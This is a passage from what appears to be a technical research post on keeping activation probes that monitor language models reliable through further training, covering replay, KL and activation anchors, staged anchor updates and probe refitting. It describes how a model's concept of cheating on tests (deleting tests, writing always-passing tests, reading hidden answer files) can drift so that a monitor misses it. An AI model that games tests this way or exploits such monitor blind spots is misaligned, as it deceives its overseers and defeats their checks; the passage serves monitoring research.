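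Output penalties can achieve a better balance if developers also mix old data into the new training, which is called replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines replay with a KL penalty and reports that this largely eliminates forgetting while the model still learns the new task. The same paper reports more forgetting in larger models, contrary to some earlier work. But these results aren't evidence that an old probe would keep working, because in the rotation example the probe fails even though the outputs are preserved.

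### An anchor can preserve an outdated concept

Developers may not want a concept to stay exactly as it was. Suppose a model's concept of cheating on a test covers deleting the test or writing one that always passes. Later, the model learns about a new trick, such as reading the expected answers from a hidden file. The concept should expand to include it. If a penalty holds the activations on examples of the new trick at their old values, the model may represent the trick somewhere else, and the monitor would miss it.

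Luo and colleagues' experiment shows that anchors can preserve obsolete concepts. Their strongest pull toward the earlier checkpoint kept the representation of expansions that no longer occurred in the training data, even though the model's output had changed. This is useful for a developer who wants to retain old knowledge, but it could mislead one who wants to monitor current behavior, because the model may no longer use the preserved concept.

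One reply is to update the anchor in stages. Developers train under a penalty, check the concept against new labeled examples, and then make the current checkpoint the new reference. Ning and colleagues do part of this in their version with stored data. For each stored sequence, it compares the model's current activations with those it had right after learning that sequence's task, not with those of the original model. This version kept more of what it had learned than the version tied to the original model. But it also had access to stored data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of newer references.

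Staged updates bring back some of the original problem because small movements add up. If each of ten stages rotates a concept by 6 degrees in the same direction, the total rotation is 60 degrees. For a vector of length 1, the activation penalty is $2 - 2\cos 6° \approx 0.011$ per stage, or about 0.11 over all ten, compared with 1 for a single 60-degree rotation. A probe refitted at each stage would keep over 99% of its signal until the next one, while the first probe would end up with half. Developers would therefore need to refit the probe along with the anchor and keep testing both on the original labeled examples.

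Another option is to let the concept move and update the probe to follow it. In the experiments on training against probes, researchers refitted the probe after every training step, using the same labeled answers each time. This tracks where the model represents the kinds of harm in those answers, but new kinds of harm would need new labels.

With both approaches, people have to look at examples to decide whether to accept a new version of the model as the next anchor, because no penalty can show whether a change in a concept is an improvement. For example, a model's concept of cheating would change whether it learned to recognize a new trick as cheating or started to treat the trick as legitimate, and its distance from the old checkpoint could be the same in both cases.
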